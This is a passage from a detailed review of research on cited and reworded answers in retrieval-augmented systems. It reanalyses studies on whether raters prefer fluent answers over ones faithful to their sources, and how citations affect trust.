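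The choice of systems to compare matters more than the arithmetic. The headline result compares raw search passages, which averaged 236 words, with GPT-4's 34-word answers from memory. To score a 3, an answer had to be "concise" and seem satisfying, while an answer with too many irrelevant details scored a 1. The paper also defines utility to include a suitable style, but the options shown to raters mention only concision. A page of search passages could hardly score well under these rules, so the result mainly shows that people would rather have an answer than look through passages for one.

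The gain from reworking a *quoted* answer must be far smaller. In the researchers' failure analysis, 144 of 554 sampled quoted answers (26%) fell short of the top mark for utility. If all 144 had scored 1, the average would be 2.48, and perfect reworking could raise it by 21%. If they had all scored 2, the average would be 2.74, and it could rise by at most 9%. About three quarters of the quoted answers already had the top mark, so their ratings could not improve on this three-point scale. A finer scale, or a direct choice between two versions, might have revealed a preference.

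Length explains much of the shortfall. The researchers coded just over half of the 144 weaker answers as too wordy. When raters had marked down a quoted answer for utility, the paraphrased version earned the top mark 65% of the time and the entailed version 90%. Both figures probably slightly overstate the benefit of reworking, because some of the quoted answers will have got a low mark from a harsh or careless rater, and a second rating of the same text would have been higher too.

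### Useful without added claims

Entailed answers scored about as well as Gemini's on fluency and perceived utility, but their citation coverage was 85%, compared with 15% for Gemini's. This is the most important comparison in the study because an entailed answer, by definition, adds no information beyond its quotes. People can find an answer more useful because it is shorter, draws the conclusion they asked for or uses familiar words, none of which requires an unsupported claim.

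GPT-4 didn't always stay within the definition, though. One third-grader question is about the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church. The quotes mention an emphasis on shared authority, which GPT-4 changed in the entailed answer to church members working together "to make sure everyone agrees". Sharing authority doesn't require agreement, so the simplification adds a new claim.

A health example contains a subtler error. Someone with diabetes asks how often to check their blood sugar, and the quoted answer consists of nine quotations, including one on how to put a drop of blood on a test strip. The entailed answer is only four sentences long and is clearly easier to use. But one quotation describes a lab test that patients get "at least twice a year, or as often as he recommends", where "he" is the doctor, and the entailed answer keeps only "at least twice a year". Dropping words usually weakens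 a claim, but dropping one side of an "or" strengthens it, because "A or B" doesn't entail A. A rater skimming for additions could easily miss this change.

### The right amount of rewording depends on the question

For the multi-step Wikipedia questions, quoted and paraphrased answers had about the same utility, and only entailed answers had higher utility. This fits the film example, where paraphrasing the four quotations still doesn't answer the yes-or-no question. Among the weaker quoted answers to these questions, 53% gave the premises without the conclusion.

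Health questions followed the same pattern for a different reason. Their sources held plenty of relevant material, and 80% of the weaker quoted answers were too long. Paraphrasing doesn't shorten an answer because it has to keep all the information. But for the third-grader questions, utility rose at each step. Words like "bicameral" and "synodical" in the sources don't suit an eight-year-old, so changing the vocabulary alone helped.

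Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation or extraction when the stakes are high and the source is already in a usable form, as when a lawyer searches for case documents. When the stakes are high but the reader needs simpler language, as when patients read their own medical records, they suggest paraphrased or entailed answers. They reserve abstractive answers for low-stakes work like brainstorming. They also suggest mixing these types within one answer. The leaflet assistant could quote the rule about children under 12 months and put the rest in friendlier words.

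Their survey asked 200 people, spread evenly over four generations, whether they would use a search engine, a chatbot or a hybrid for a medical issue, a trivia game, a tax return, and explaining science to a young niece. For high-stakes questions, people who had used both kinds of tool preferred search engines to chatbots, for reasons such as reliability, the variety of sources and knowing where an answer comes from. They valued chatbots for convenience and personalised answers.

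This seems to conflict with the ratings, in which reworked health answers beat quoted ones. But the survey asked people to choose a tool for their own problem, while the raters scored answers to strangers' questions and saw no citations. A worried parent might care more than a paid rater about reading the leaflet's exact words. The survey also dates from 2024, and the published comparison leaves out the hybrid option because few respondents had used such tools. Search engines that answer in prose with citations now blur the distinction the comparison relied on.

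### Rewording makes an answer slower to check

Raters took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, although the information was supposed to be identical. Some of the freest answers took up to three times as long as quoted ones. Unsupported sentences take longer to judge, but the pattern held even among sentences that passed the check. GPT-4's answers from memory probably took longer partly because they had more citations per sentence. But Gemini's answers had one citation per cited sentence and still took longer to check than any of the versions built from quotes.

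The instructions gave quotations some advantage by telling raters to trust that every quotation matched its source word for word. Raters only had to decide whether a quotation was out of context. Readers of a real product could skip checking the wording only if the software guaranteed exact copying.

Even an exact quotation can mislead. One answer quoted the statement that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one. On the source page, that sentence was an option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers found only three such cases among 1,383 sampled citations in quoted answers.

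Checking becomes harder still if a system rewords the source before it answers. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that shorten retrieved passages and then cite the shortened text. With one summarising method, citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries but 0.12 against the original sentences that a model could trace them to. A method that selected whole source sentences scored 0.49 on both. All the judgements were automated and could miss support spread over several sentences. The same model traced the sentences and scored the citations, so its errors could have pushed the scores in either direction. The gap still shows that a citation can look sound while pointing to text that another model wrote.

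People may be able to check an answer without the whole document. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI-extracted answers against retrieved passages were about as accurate as people who had the full source text, and the passages offered a reasonable compromise between accuracy and speed.

### Newer comparisons of original and reworded text

GPT-4 and the 2024 version of Gemini are long out of date, and their citation figures don't describe current systems. Raters marked quotations down for problems in the sources, such as length and unsuitable vocabulary, and these are more likely to still apply. None of the more recent studies repeats the five-way comparison, but they mostly also find that readers like rewording. For instance, Gienapp and colleagues' crowd workers ranked GPT-4o's reworded lists above human lists that copied more from the sources.

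In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with language-model revisions meant to improve them. They tended to prefer the revisions, most strongly for clarity and excitement, even though they generally expressed negative attitudes towards model-written prose. They split on trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the originals and others the revisions, so an average rating would hide two opposite preferences.

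Knowing how a text was produced can also change whether people prefer it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants chose among abstracts that a person had written, a model had edited or a model had generated. They chose the edited ones 45% of the time and each of the others 27–28%. This preference came mainly from participants who had been told how each abstract was produced, 55% of whom chose the edited version. Among those who had to guess, the differences weren't significant. Participants may therefore have chosen the edited abstracts partly because they liked the idea of a human author with a machine editor. Labelling a leaflet assistant's answers "reworded from official advice" might have a similar effect.

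*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers only with passages copied from them. This prevents the model from inventing text, but the system still has to pick the right words. On 100 pairs of questions and passages, the best model scored 53.6 out of 100 for overlap with the words that researchers had highlighted. The researchers also found the task hard. For one query, they highlighted 2% of one relevant passage and 76% of another. The test measures agreement with experts' highlighting, so it doesn't show whether readers would like the resulting answers.

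### More from the textbook, with no clear loss of satisfaction

Worledge and colleagues held the evidence roughly constant and varied the wording. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, kept answers for programming students conversational and tried to base more of each answer on the source. They had six models use textbooks on Java, Python and Pharo to answer 90 popular questions from the forum Stack Overflow.

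Their method starts from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory of explanation. They read him as saying that a good explanation answers the question someone asked and the unspoken questions that person needs answered to understand it. A student who asks "What is dependency injection?" may first need to know what a dependency is. An ordinary RAG system retrieves text only for the question as asked, so the model fills in the background from its training. When one student asked how to read a file in Pharo, GPT-4o recommended a tool called UTF8TextConverter, which the Pharo textbook never mentions.

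*Chain-of-illocution* prompting looks up the background as well:

1. A model reads the textbook in advance and writes questions that each paragraph answers, nearly 41,000 of them for the Java book.
2. When a student asks something, the system finds 25 related questions in this bank and adds some of the form "What is X?"
3. It searches the textbook for each one, discards those without supporting passages and keeps the best five.
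4. The model receives the student's question, the five extra questions and the passages for all of them, and writes its explanation.

A program measures *textbook adherence* by splitting each explanation into clauses and calculating the share that closely resemble a clause in the textbook. This doesn't test whether the textbook entails a clause, so the program might count one with a misplaced "not" and miss a sound inference that is worded differently.

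With ordinary RAG, median adherence ranged from 22% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Chain-of-illocution raised adherence by an average of 34% in relative terms. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, went from 40% to 52%. The largest gain was 64%, for the smaller of two Llama 3 models. The smallest was 8%, for GPT-4o, and was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's published medians, 22.2% before and 33.3% after, imply a 50% gain, but only the 8% figure is consistent with the 34% average. All six models are now old, and even the best ended with little more than half of its clauses close to the textbook.

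Sticking closer to the retrieved text didn't always make an answer better. When the search missed the Pharo book's brief mention of an operator called "yourself", smaller models wrongly told the student that the operator didn't exist. Larger models usually avoided this mistake by using knowledge from their training.

The researchers then tested whether adding chain-of-illocution to RAG lowered people's ratings of the explanations. They recruited 220 people with programming experience and kept 165 after removing those who rushed or gave every answer full marks. For each of six questions, participants rated one explanation from a model without the textbook, one from ordinary RAG and one from RAG with chain-of-illocution. They scored each explanation from 0 to 10 for satisfaction, relevance and perceived correctness. Ninety people rated GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations and 75 rated GPT-4o's. Adding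 chain-of-illocution to RAG produced no statistically significant drop in any of the three ratings.

Sovrano and Bacchelli conclude that the method "does not compromise user satisfaction", but a non-significant result can't establish that. The data are compatible with no drop, but they may also be compatible with a small one. For example, if the average difference were −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to +0.2, the result would not be significant, yet a loss of half a point would remain quite possible. Mody likewise cautions that failing to find a difference between compression methods doesn't establish that they are equivalent.

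To show that satisfaction holds up, researchers would need a non-inferiority test. They would decide beforehand how large a loss they could accept, say 0.3 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above −0.3. Sovrano and Bacchelli set no such limit. They calculated the sample size needed for the adherence scores, and they warn against applying that calculation to their other tests.

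If the difference between a person's ratings of the two methods had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the study, with groups of 75 and 90 people, would detect a true drop of half a point roughly three times in four, but a drop of a quarter point only about three times in ten. A large loss of satisfaction is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The GPT-4o half of the user study provides even less evidence about how raters respond to adherence, because chain-of-illocution barely changed how closely GPT-4o followed the textbook. The user study did not include the Llama model with the largest gain in adherence.

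People didn't prefer explanations that adhered to the textbook either. They rated explanations from models without the textbook, which had a median adherence of 0%, about as highly as the RAG versions. The models could already answer these popular questions, and raters could check correctness against an accepted Stack Overflow answer on the screen, which an explanation could match without resembling anything in the textbook.

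The researchers also removed the page references before showing the explanations, so that they wouldn't have to provide the textbook. Raters therefore compared only the prose, and an explanation got no credit for being traceable to a page in the textbook. Worledge and colleagues removed citation markers for their utility ratings too, so neither study measured how much people value an answer that they can check.

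Leaving the page references in could have raised or lowered the ratings. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones, but trusted the answers less when they checked the citations. Page references might therefore have raised an explanation's scores whether or not the textbook supported it.

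## Do people still choose an answer that its source does not support?

Readers can like a reworded answer that adds nothing to its source, as Worledge and colleagues found with their entailed answers. But real systems often add claims when they reword, so raters may choose an answer that contains mistakes because they like its style. In a 2023 study by Chiesurin and colleagues, raters chose answers from GPT-3, the model family that came before ChatGPT, twice as often as those from a more faithful system. Almost half of the GPT-3 answers they chose were unfaithful.

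### GPT-3 against a more faithful system

The questions came from TopiOCQA, a set of conversations in which one person asks about a topic and another answers from Wikipedia. The researchers compared four kinds of answer. The first came from a system that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on these conversations and that answered from passages it found in Wikipedia. The second came from GPT-3 with passages from the same search program, and the third from GPT-3 without any passages. The fourth was the human answers in TopiOCQA.

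Two annotators, one of them a member of the research team, judged 500 answers of each kind against the Wikipedia passage that holds the right answer. A program measured the style of the answers:

| Answers | Average words | Fragments | Share of the question's words repeated | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | 9 | 65% | 9% | 62.4% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3 with retrieval | 24 | 14% | 37% | 46.2% | 39.6% |
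| GPT-3 from memory | 20 | 13% | 38% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Human | 11 | 57% | 11% | 98.6% | 93.0% |

The fine-tuned system had learned to answer in fragments, as people do, while GPT-3 mostly wrote full sentences that repeated the question's wording. For the question "When can she have honey?", a typical human-style answer would be "After her first birthday", and a typical GPT-3-style answer would be "She can have honey after her first birthday."

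Crowd workers then voted on 250 of the questions. They saw the conversation, the Wikipedia passage and two answers, one of them always from the fine-tuned system. Five workers judged each pair, which makes 1,250 votes per contest. GPT-3 with retrieval received 70% of the votes and the fine-tuned system 33%. These shares add up to more than 100% because a worker could mark both answers as high quality, which counted for each. Taking out the overlap gives this picture:

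| Opponent of the fine-tuned system | Opponent only | Fine-tuned system only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with retrieval | 54% | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-3 from memory | 43% | 41% | 2% | 14% |
| Human | 45% | 17% | 29% | 9% |

Of the 883 votes for GPT-3 with retrieval, 424 (48%) went to answers that the annotators had judged unfaithful. Chiesurin and colleagues say their most striking result is that people "preferred unfaithful responses over faithful ones", or rejected both, even though they could see the source passage.

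### What the 48% leaves out

The 48% describes the answers that won votes. It isn't the chance that a rater chooses an unfaithful answer, which also depends on how many unfaithful answers the raters saw. If nine in ten of GPT-3's answers had been unfaithful, a share of 48% among the winners would point to a strong taste for faithful ones. The two quantities are related by Bayes' rule:

P(chosen | unfaithful) = P(unfaithful | chosen) × P(chosen) / P(unfaithful)

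Among the 500 answers that the annotators judged, 60.4% of those from GPT-3 with retrieval were unfaithful. If the 250 voting questions had the same mix, raters chose GPT-3's answer 56% of the time when it was unfaithful (0.48 × 0.706 / 0.604) and 93% of the time when it was faithful. On that assumption, raters favoured faithful answers, and GPT-3 received so many votes for unfaithful answers because it produced so many of them.

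That assumption may be wrong. The paper mentions only "a sample of 250 faithful and unfaithful instances", which could mean a random draw or a deliberate balance. If half the answers were faithful, the chances would be 73% for a faithful answer and 68% for an unfaithful one, a much smaller difference. The chances would be equal if 52% of the sampled answers were faithful, and above that share raters would have favoured the unfaithful ones. The vote counts alone allow any share from 37% to 66%, so they can't show which kind of answer raters favoured.

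A comparison across all the contests makes a taste for unfaithful answers look unlikely:

| Answers | Faithful among all 500 | Faithful among those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with retrieval | 39.6% | 52% |
| GPT-3 from memory | 22.0% | 33% |
| Human | 93.0% | 94% |
| Fine-tuned system | 57.8% | 84–95%, depending on the opponent |

The chosen answers were more faithful than the full set in every row, though only barely for the human answers. The gap is largest for the fine-tuned system. Raters could have been indifferent to its errors only if at least 84% of its sampled answers were faithful, which is far above its usual rate. One possible reason for the gap is that a fragment contains little except the answer itself. If the reply to a question about the capital of Spain is just "Castellano", it is wrong and offers nothing else, whereas a longer reply can contain an error and still tell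 the reader something useful.

Even a correct base rate wouldn't show how often raters chose an unfaithful answer over a faithful one. That requires counting only the pairs in which exactly one answer was faithful, which the researchers don't report separately. In other pairs, both answers could be unfaithful, for instance because the shared search program missed the right passage. At the overall rates, as many as 42% of the pairs could have been like this, or about 527 of the 1,250 votes. That is more than the 424 votes for unfaithful GPT-3 answers, so all 424 could have come from pairs with no faithful answer. That would be a strange coincidence, but it is consistent with the published totals.

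An answer marked "unfaithful" could still be true. The annotators often saw extra information that wasn't in the passage but might have been correct, and nobody checked whether it was. Such answers resemble the botulism reply about the honey muffin, which goes beyond the leaflet but doesn't contradict it. GPT-3 with retrieval wrote from several passages, but the annotators compared its answers with only one, so they would have marked a claim as unfaithful even if another passage supported it.

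### Raters responded to both style and faithfulness

Style stays roughly constant in two comparisons among the contests. GPT-3 wrote similarly with and without retrieval, but retrieval raised its share of faithful answers from 22% to 40%. Its share of votes against the same opponent rose from 45% to 70%. The human answers and the fine-tuned system's answers were also alike in style, with short fragments and little repetition. The human answers were more faithful, and they won by 74% to 46%.

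Both comparisons suggest that raters noticed faithfulness or something correlated with it. Retrieval probably also made GPT-3's answers more specific. Annotators who judged plausibility without looking at the passage found 100% of the answers plausible with retrieval, up from 92% without it, so some raters may have been rewarding plausibility.

But faithfulness can't explain why GPT-3 with retrieval beat the fine-tuned system. Its answers were less faithful, yet raters who picked a single winner preferred them by more than three to one. Chiesurin and colleagues attribute this largely to GPT-3's repetition of the user's words. GPT-3's answers were also more than twice as long, usually came in full sentences and had more room for detail, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences led raters to prefer them. Repetition wasn't necessary, since the human answers repeated only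 11% of the question's words and won by a similar margin.

The raters' optional comments suggest that content as well as style influenced their choices. The passage was mentioned in 27 of 558 comments (5%) from people who preferred a GPT-3 answer and 76 of 359 (21%) from people who preferred the fine-tuned system. GPT-3's supporters more often mentioned the amount and variety of information or the conversational style. A rater can check a passage without writing about it, so these percentages don't measure how many raters checked. The instructions may have discouraged checking, because they described the passage as a document "to back up the claims made in the answers", which a hurried worker could take as an assurance that it supported them.

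### Repeating the question and earning trust

To isolate the effect of style, Chiesurin and colleagues ran a separate experiment on trust. They took 15 pairs of answers for each of three features and edited them so that the two answers in a pair differed only in that feature. Twenty people judged each pair. They saw the conversation but no source, and picked the more trustworthy answer:

| Feature | Trusted the answer with it | Trusted the answer without it | Couldn't decide |
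|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats much of the question's wording | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| Is a full sentence instead of a fragment | 66% | 26% | 7% |
| Contains a pronoun such as "it" | 31% | 49% | 19% |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the 300 votes on each feature weren't independent because 38 people supplied all the votes. The 20 judges reached a majority on only 53% of the pronoun pairs, compared with 80% of the repetition pairs and 86% of the fragment pairs.

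The results conflict with what linguists had observed in human conversation, where people who understand each other tend to drop words and use pronouns. If someone asks "When can she have honey?", the reply "After her first birthday" leaves out what both speakers already know, which shows that the answerer understood the question. The researchers suggest that people may want stronger evidence of understanding from a machine than from another person, and a full restatement provides it. Raters therefore trusted a style that was less like ordinary talk, although it is usually called "conversational".

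This experiment can't show that repetition leads people to accept false answers, because the researchers used only faithful answers and told participants that all of them were correct. Participants could compare only their wording. A test of misplaced trust would need faithful and unfaithful answers in both styles, and participants should not be told that the answers are correct.

Repetition also distorts some automatic scores. One common measure of groundedness counts the words an answer shares with its source. On that measure, GPT-3 with retrieval scored 28.4 and the fine-tuned system 21.3, the reverse of the annotators' ranking. Many of the shared words came from the question. Removing those words lowered GPT-3's score by 5.8 points and the fine-tuned system's by 2.3. GPT-3 still scored higher, so repetition explains only part of the disagreement between the measure and the annotators.

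### Dialogues rewritten to be faithful

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that removing unsupported remarks from a conversation doesn't make it duller. It starts from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one person, the "wizard", uses Wikipedia passages to tell another, the "seeker", about a topic. Only 20.9% of the wizards' remarks were faithful to the passage, largely because the wizards made things up about themselves. For example, when a seeker who was afraid of sharks asked whether the wizard surfed, the wizard claimed to love surfing.

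Ten trained crowd workers rewrote 21,447 remarks, about 85% of the total, to follow the passage. They had to paraphrase the passage instead of copying it, and to admit when it held no answer. In the rewritten surfing conversation, the wizard says that it is a bot and can't surf, sympathises about the sharks, and explains from the passage what surfers do. In a check of 500 edited remarks, 94.4% were faithful.

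The researchers then trained models on the original and the edited conversations and had three people judge 200 responses from each. The table shows the results for T5, an older Google model. The comparison model was trained on the original Wizard of Wikipedia conversations in the top two rows, and on the collection named in each of the other rows. Engagement scores run from 1 to 4.

| Test conversations | Unsupported responses: original → edited training data | Engagement: original → edited training data |
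|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8% → 23.2% | 1.72 → 2.33 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% → 24.2% | 1.39 → 2.78 |
| CMU-DoG (films) | 68.4% → 48.4% | 1.57 → 2.14 |
| TopicalChat (mixed topics) | 71.4% → 41.0% | 2.56 → 2.20 |

Engagement rose in three of the four tests and fell on TopicalChat. Dziri and colleagues write that engagement also fell on CMU-DoG, but their figures show an increase.

The comparison doesn't show whether raters would find unfaithful answers more engaging than faithful ones, because they scored a response for engagement only if they had first judged it faithful. A lively but false story about a surfing trip, for example, got no engagement score. For the model trained on the original data, the average engagement score therefore covers only the minority of responses that stuck to the passage. Nearly all the faithful remarks in the original conversations were plain statements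 of fact, so that model had mostly learned to be faithful in a dry way.

Besides making the responses faithful, workers were instructed to respond to the seeker, avoid bland remarks such as "That's nice" and keep the conversation moving. More than a third of the faithful edited remarks asked a follow-up question. Raters judged engagement by whether a response prompts further replies, so these questions probably raised the scores directly. Dziri and colleagues show that a model can be both more faithful and more engaging if people write the training examples with both aims in mind, but no one in the study chose between a faithful response and an unfaithful one.

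### Votes from people with their own questions

The raters in these experiments judged answers to other people's questions, whereas *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) collected votes from people who had asked the questions themselves. Visitors to a public website typed a request and saw replies from two unnamed models, usually with web search and clickable citations. They could vote for either reply, call a tie or mark both as bad. In seven weeks from March 2025, the site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the requests were simple factual lookups.

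A person who asked the question knows what they wanted, whereas an outside rater has to guess. To check that visitors weren't voting at random, the researchers had three experts judge 100 of the pairs. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, while random voting would give 50%. If each pair has a better answer, and visitors and experts each pick it independently with the same probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. In that case, the votes would be noisy but informative. They still may not show whether the sources support an answer, because an expert and a visitor can both prefer it for its clarity, its length or its long list of references. With 100 pairs or fewer, the 68% also has a margin of error of at least nine points.

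The votes didn't closely follow factual accuracy either. Nearly all the systems could find simple facts, so people chose between them on other grounds. On 500 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search answered 90.6% correctly and the small GPT-4o mini with search 91.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Gemini won 66.7% of its contests in the votes, while GPT-4o mini won 29.3%.

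### Does searching win votes?

Miroyan and colleagues also tested whether people prefer answers from a model that can search the web. In Text Arena, the site's general chat section, they pitted Gemini 2.5 Pro with search only against the same model without it, and hid the citations to keep them from swaying the vote. In Search Arena, the version without search competed against a range of models that had it.

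| Where | Contests | Search preferred | No search preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Arena | 544 | 143 (26%) | 156 (29%) | 245 (45%) |
| Search Arena | 315 | 126 (40%) | 90 (29%) | 99 (31%) |

The model performed about equally well with and without search in Text Arena (p = 0.244), but the version without search lost in Search Arena (p = 0.009). Both p-values match a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.49 and 0.02 and lead to the same conclusions.

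For factual lookups, people preferred the version with search even in Text Arena, where they couldn't see any citations (p = 0.012). The text itself must have been better in some way, perhaps because it had more exact dates and figures. For tasks such as summarising or rephrasing, people leaned towards the version without search, whose answers more often used lists and headings, though this result was weaker (p = 0.077).

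The larger advantage for search in Search Arena is harder to interpret. Visitors there expected up-to-date answers and asked more questions that needed them. They could also see that one answer had references and the other had none. The contests compared different models, rather than the same Gemini with and without search. Web access also doesn't guarantee that sources support an answer, because a model can find a good page and misreport it. Nobody checked the answers in these contests for such errors.

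### How much does length matter?

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model with added terms for length and citations to estimate how each feature goes with winning. To turn a coefficient into a probability, one has to know the units. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind the original Chatbot Arena, sets out the method that they followed. For each pair of answers, the length feature starts as

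(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) is barely longer than one of 500, and the formula gives 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the formula gives 0.33. The analysts then normalise the result, which usually means dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between pairs. On that reading, a coefficient β describes two equally strong models whose answers differ by one standard deviation, and the answer with more of the feature wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)):

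| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, all requests | 0.334 | 58% |
| Longer, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| More citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| More citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 57% |

If the coefficient applied directly to the unscaled formula, the effects would be even smaller. An answer twice as long as its rival would win 53% of the time, and an answer of any length would win at most 58%.

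A shift from 50% to 58% is modest for a single vote, but it can move a model many places in a ranking where many models are close together. When LMSYS adjusted the Chatbot Arena ranking for length in 2024, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 15th. The length coefficient was 0.249 or 0.267, depending on whether the analysis also adjusted for formatting. LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, found 0.238. Length was by far the largest style effect in both analyses. The higher coefficient in Search Arena doesn't necessarily mean that people who search care more about length, because a standard deviation may cover a different range of lengths there.

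LMSYS warn that length may go along with quality, since a model that explains its reasoning may give answers that are both longer and more often right. The lower figure for factual lookups fits the idea that people want content rather than length. An extra paragraph is probably more useful to someone who wants an analysis than to someone who asks when the *Mona Lisa* was painted.

### Citations that don't support the claim

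The Search Arena finding most relevant to whether sources support answers concerns citations. Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 780 conversations and downloaded more than 20,000 of the web pages cited in the answers. A Gemini model split each answer into claims with their citations and labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts checked some of the labels.

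Supporting and irrelevant citations were almost equally associated with winning, at 57.1% and 56.8%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users "do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations". If so, a system could win votes by adding random references.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion so firmly. By a rough calculation, 780 votes give each coefficient a margin of error of at least ±0.14, and the difference between the two coefficients has a margin of about ±0.2. Supporting citations could therefore be worth up to about five percentage points more or less than irrelevant ones. The lack of a measured effect for contradictions is even weaker evidence. If answers seldom cite a page that contradicts them, a sample of this size could easily miss a strong dislike of such answers.

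The "irrelevant" label also covers a range of cases. The labelling model had no option for partial support, so it had to put half-right claims into one of three categories that didn't fit. When the researchers read examples, they found invented connections, pages only loosely related to the claim, and inferences that strayed slightly from the page. Liking an answer with a slightly stretched inference doesn't show the same indifference to sourcing as liking one with an invented connection.

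All of these figures are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer that makes more claims is likely to be longer, cover more of the topic and have more citations of every kind, so people who vote for its coverage will appear to be voting for its irrelevant citations too. Across models, more citations didn't always go with more votes. Models that reason at length before answering were among the most successful, even though they tended to cite fewer sources than similar models that don't. In a summary for the voting site, King, Miroyan and Wu write that having more citations "makes a model more likely to win a vote", but the votes can't show that citations cause wins.

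The kind of source mattered less than the number of sources. Answers that cited technical sites, blogs and forums, or social media did slightly better than others, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The coefficients were between 0.057 and 0.073 in absolute value, each equivalent to a shift of less than two percentage points. Answers citing Wikipedia may do worse because its articles are broad and often out of date on the news. In one case, the losing answer cited Wikipedia on a recent sports question. Voting against such an answer because of its source would be sensible.

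### Experiments that add or remove citations

Experiments can show whether citations themselves change people's opinions of an answer by keeping the text the same. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, including inflation, vaccines and gun control. Some saw the answers with references and others without. Both groups rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and said how willing they would be to share it.

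References raised both trust and willingness to share. Within the group that saw references, the researchers varied whether these were valid or invalid (broken or invented, for example) and found no difference in either rating. The effect of references was significant for inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six topics.

Chiesurin and colleagues changed the wording of an answer without affecting its truth. Li and Aral kept the wording the same and changed the references. People's trust changed in both experiments, although the information stayed the same. The most direct test of whether people choose unsupported answers would keep the wording and references as similar as possible and change only whether the source supports the claim.

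In a trial by Ding and colleagues, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in the replies. They trusted replies with random citations less than replies with relevant ones. The random links came from other participants' questions, so anyone who looked at the web address could see that something was wrong. An invented reference on the right topic is much harder to spot, which may be why the participants in Li and Aral's experiment reacted differently.

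In the trial by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. This makes it less likely that the number of citations directly caused the wins in Search Arena, though the tasks were different. Someone rating a single reply may need only one reference to feel reassured, while someone comparing two replies can see which has more references and may take the longer list as a sign of more thorough work.

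## Can raters tell a faithful answer from one that only sounds faithful?

Chiesurin and colleagues' raters often chose unfaithful answers even though the source was on the screen, and in Search Arena irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones. Raters may not have noticed that the source didn't support the answer, or they may have noticed but cared more about something else, such as a clear explanation.

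Showing raters the evidence can improve their votes if they don't notice that a claim is unsupported, but not if they notice and don't mind. In that case, the team has to measure support separately. Not minding can also be reasonable. For example, a mother who learns that the leaflet never mentions botulism may still prefer the reply that does.

Votes alone can't separate the two explanations. Suppose raters choose between a dry, supported answer and a livelier one with an unsupported claim. A share n of them notice the problem, and a share m of those who notice mind enough to choose the dry answer. Everyone else picks the livelier one. Then

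share choosing the unsupported answer = 1 − nm

Suppose raters choose the answer with unsupported claims unless they notice the problem and mind it. If 70% choose that answer, perhaps 30% noticed and all of them minded, or perhaps everyone noticed and only 30% minded. If the team then puts the relevant line of the source next to each claim, so that everyone notices, the unsupported answer's share falls to 0 in the first case and stays at 70% in the second. If half had noticed and 60% of those minded, it falls to 40%.

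In practice n won't reach 1, because some raters ignore what is on the screen. A large shift in the votes therefore strongly suggests that raters hadn't noticed, but if the votes don't change, raters may just not have read the evidence.

### What happens when raters see where an answer came from

Łajewska and Balog (2026) ran something close to this test in *Trust Me on This*. They took 30 questions from a TREC collection of conversational searches and produced two answers to each, one designed to be better. The better answers drew on relevant passages. For 20 of the questions, a model wrote the weaker answer using only what it had learned in training. For the other 10, it used passages that covered only one aspect of the topic.

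Crowd workers saw the two answers in random order and marked on a five-point scale which one they trusted more. They then judged the same pair again with an explanation beside each answer. Ten workers judged each question, which gave 300 judgements without explanations and 300 with them.

Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 cases (28%) without explanations and 165 (55%) with them. They could also give a neutral response, so the other 216 judgements made without explanations weren't all votes for the weaker answer. The 28% doesn't show that most workers mistook the weaker answer for the better one. Some may have seen no difference between two plausible texts.

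In 69 of the 300 cases, a worker switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Each type of explanation covered 10 questions and 100 of the cases:

| Explanation | Beside the better answer | Beside the weaker answer | Switches to the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source attribution | A list of supporting passages | A note that the answer has no traceable origin | 23 |
| Factual grounding | Passages linked to the statements they support | A note that no verifiable references support the answer | 27 |
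| Information coverage | A note that the answer covers several aspects | A note that it covers one aspect and may miss others | 19 |

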